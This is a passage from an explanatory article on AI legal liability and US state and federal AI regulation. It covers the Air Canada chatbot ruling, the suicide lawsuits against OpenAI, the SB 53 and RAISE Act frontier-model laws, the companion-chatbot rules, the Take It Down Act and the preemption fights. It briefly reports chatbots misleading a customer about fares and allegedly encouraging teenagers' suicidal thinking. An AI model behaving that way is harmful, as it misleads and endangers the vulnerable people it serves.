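A much smaller case in Canada did reach a decision on the merits. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow retroactive claims. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

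The tribunal had an easier task than the courts in the suicide cases. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The chain of causation was also short, and the loss was financial. OpenAI argues that responsibility lies with the user and with causes that predate the product, not that ChatGPT is responsible for itself.

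### Where the OpenAI suits stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI from around California. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported grouping the cases and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which barred the parties from filing motions over evidence or further challenges to the claims. The pause held up the Raines, who had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs.

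Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. No jury has heard *Raine*.

One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). Because Mathias died months after OpenAI had introduced parental controls in response to *Raine*, the case could test whether the company's later safeguards were adequate.

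OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. California precedent could help either side. In 2023 a state judge there dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta after finding Facebook closer to a service than a product. A federal judge in California, hearing claims that social media had addicted teenagers, instead examined each disputed feature separately. That approach suits the families better, because they can challenge ChatGPT's memory or its handling of long conversations without showing that the whole system is a product. They could also win by proving negligence, without strict liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

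Duty is harder to establish when the victim never used the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This argument is stronger than it would be in *Raine*, where the person at risk was OpenAI's customer and was telling ChatGPT about his intentions.

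Eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can usually seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that the product caused anyone's death, so these suits largely avoid the question of causation, which is the basis of OpenAI's defence in *Raine*.

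## State AI laws and the federal effort to override them

The attorneys general who are suing OpenAI rely on general laws against deceiving the public. Since 2024, state legislatures have also passed bills specifically for AI companies, and President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override them. Belanger's beat includes this dispute, but public sources outside Ars Technica do not show which of these laws she has covered. Her colleague Jon Brodkin, for example, wrote the site's April 2025 story on the Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images.

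A statute binds every company that meets its definition, while a court judgment binds only the parties to the case. A statute also sets out beforehand what a company must disclose or prevent, instead of leaving a jury to decide afterwards whether the company was careful enough, as in a negligence suit. A public official usually enforces the statute and can act before anyone is hurt. Damages depend on the victim's loss, but a statutory penalty is normally capped, sometimes at a low amount. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, while the penalty for breaching California's main AI safety law is at most $1 million.

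### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers in California and New York identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (New York, in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
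| Who is bound | Developers of models above the threshold that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above the threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million a year | As in SB 53 |
| What they must do | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a detailed framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
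| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services and state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill passed both houses easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

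Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of computing power, so his objection to size can't fully explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. The bills differ more in the duties they impose than in their definition of the models covered. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that the AI commits autonomously, or loss of control over the model.

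A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. But if the company ignores its published plan, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Plaintiffs could also use the plan in court. The Raines built much of their case on OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT, and the victims of a larger disaster could do the same with a safety plan.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate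 specificity." The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the act close to California's. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to another firm, Davis Polk. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the duties may become stricter without a new vote.

These fines alone will not deter a large company. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 requires to publish a framework. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations, but that figure appears to come from an earlier draft. Under SB 1047, penalties would have risen with the amount spent on computing power for a model, so a developer that spent $1 billion could have owed $100 million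 for a first violation that caused harm.

SB 53 also lets companies assess themselves. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to address this, SB 813 and AB 1405. They provide for independent organisations that can assess AI models and for a state registry of auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The state has until January 2028 to set criteria for the organisations and until January 2029 to open the registry.

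### Companion chatbots and intimate images

Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind children of this every three hours, and have a protocol for responding to talk of self-harm, according to TechInformed. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

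Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets users sue to enforce it. Someone injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The plaintiff still has to link the injury to the violation, but does not have to prove that the chatbot was a defective product, or a product at all. Being able to recover legal fees also makes it easier to find a lawyer for a case worth little in damages.

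The child-safety groups Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight supported a much stricter rival bill, AB 1064. It would have kept chatbots from children unless the company showed that they were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, CalMatters (2025) reported. Newsom vetoed it. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed industry pressure. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI chatbots* cites Tech Oversight's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against such measures.

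Steyer has a point about the reminders, because a teenager can know that a chatbot is not human and still depend on it. The self-harm protocol is more useful, although Adam Raine died despite the referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave him. California's later laws go further. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed a package in September 2026 that limits chatbot sessions for children. It also requires companies to assess the risks before they launch a new chatbot, with fines of up to $1 million per child harmed.

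Another California law from 2025, AB 316, directly affects the lawsuits by barring defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Canadian tribunal thought Air Canada was making this kind of argument about its chatbot.

Congress has moved fastest on intimate images. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The criminal ban took effect at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), while websites and apps had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency,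 enforces that duty. In April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the act, for AI images of adults and children in his neighbourhood. He later received a 15-year sentence.

The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) presents the act as the culmination of decades of pressure on Section 230. Section 230's liability shield has never covered federal crimes, and Congress can still impose new duties on platforms. But the act applies to people who publish images and platforms that host them, so it does less about companies whose tools create the images. This gap became obvious when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to digitally undress real women in photographs. A separate bill that would let victims sue over such fakes passed the Senate in January 2026.

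Civil liberties groups support the aim of the Take It Down Act but fear abuse of the removal system. A platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to delete material before checking the complaint, and the act, unlike copyright law, gives the person who posted it no formal way to object. Trump had also said that he would use the law himself. Brodkin's headline in Ars Technica included this concern in the words "critics warn Trump could use it against enemies." The headline properly attributed the warning, but it gave a possible misuse of the law more prominence than the victims Congress meant to protect.

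### How federal law can override state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land." Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did in Section 230, which bars liability under any inconsistent state law. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety, so state laws on the subject have little federal law to conflict with.

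An executive order cannot fill that gap because it only instructs federal agencies. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 directs them to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring these challenges. To win, it has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, for example by burdening trade between states or by compelling companies to speak. An agency can preempt state law with a regulation only if Congress has given it the power to do so.

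The order also threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous AI laws, so a state may back down even if it hasn't lost in court. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The president has limited power to override state laws himself, so the order directs his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt them. The bill was supposed to exempt child-safety laws, which would protect much of SB 243.

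Congressional Republicans had already tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, when House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax bill that would have banned states and localities from regulating AI for ten years (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*). Senator Ted Cruz's version would instead have given states a share of a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they paused AI regulation for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion in federal broadband funding at risk, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Cruz then proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. Lawfare points out that this bill could not rescind state laws or take away anyone's right to sue.

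A broad preemption law might block lawsuits under state law as well as state AI regulations. The claims in *Raine* rest on California law, so the exact wording would matter greatly to the families suing OpenAI. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law that stops states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices also barred patients from suing under state law over the design of a device that had been through the federal regulator's full approval process. If Congress used similar words for AI without expressly preserving lawsuits, companies would argue that the families' claims were preempted too.

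### One national standard or fifty

Supporters of a national standard argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that a company should not have to follow what Trump's order calls "50 discordant" sets of rules. They also say that large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply but start-ups cannot, and that the delay helps China. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's audit laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. A national standard need not be weak. OpenAI, which supported the California laws, wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

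Supporters of state action reply that there is no national standard to wait for. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says SB 53 fills "a void Congress has left open." Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the consumer group Public Citizen called Cruz's funding condition "backdoor preemption" and said it would force states to choose between protecting their residents and giving them broadband.

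The states had the stronger argument in 2025, because the ten-year ban would have removed their rules without replacing them. The complaint about conflicting rules is also weak for frontier models, because New York deliberately followed California. It is more persuasive for chatbots, hiring software and other products on which many states are legislating at once. Newsom himself has called for strong national rules, so much of the disagreement is about whether federal law should allow states to set stricter rules of their own.

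### After the November 2026 elections

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. It combined a federal framework with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

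By September, Cruz was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Senate Republican leader John Thune. LaCasse links the wider interest in Congress to recent cyber incidents and fears that developers could lose control of their models (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But late that month, News From The States reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

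Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute expects members to want heavy regulation but notes that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) also think a federal standard is possible, but they do not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

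Democrats cannot pass a strict national law without many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Republicans now need Democratic support to preempt the states. Unless the outgoing Congress acts in its last weeks, the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January, two days before the new members take their seats.
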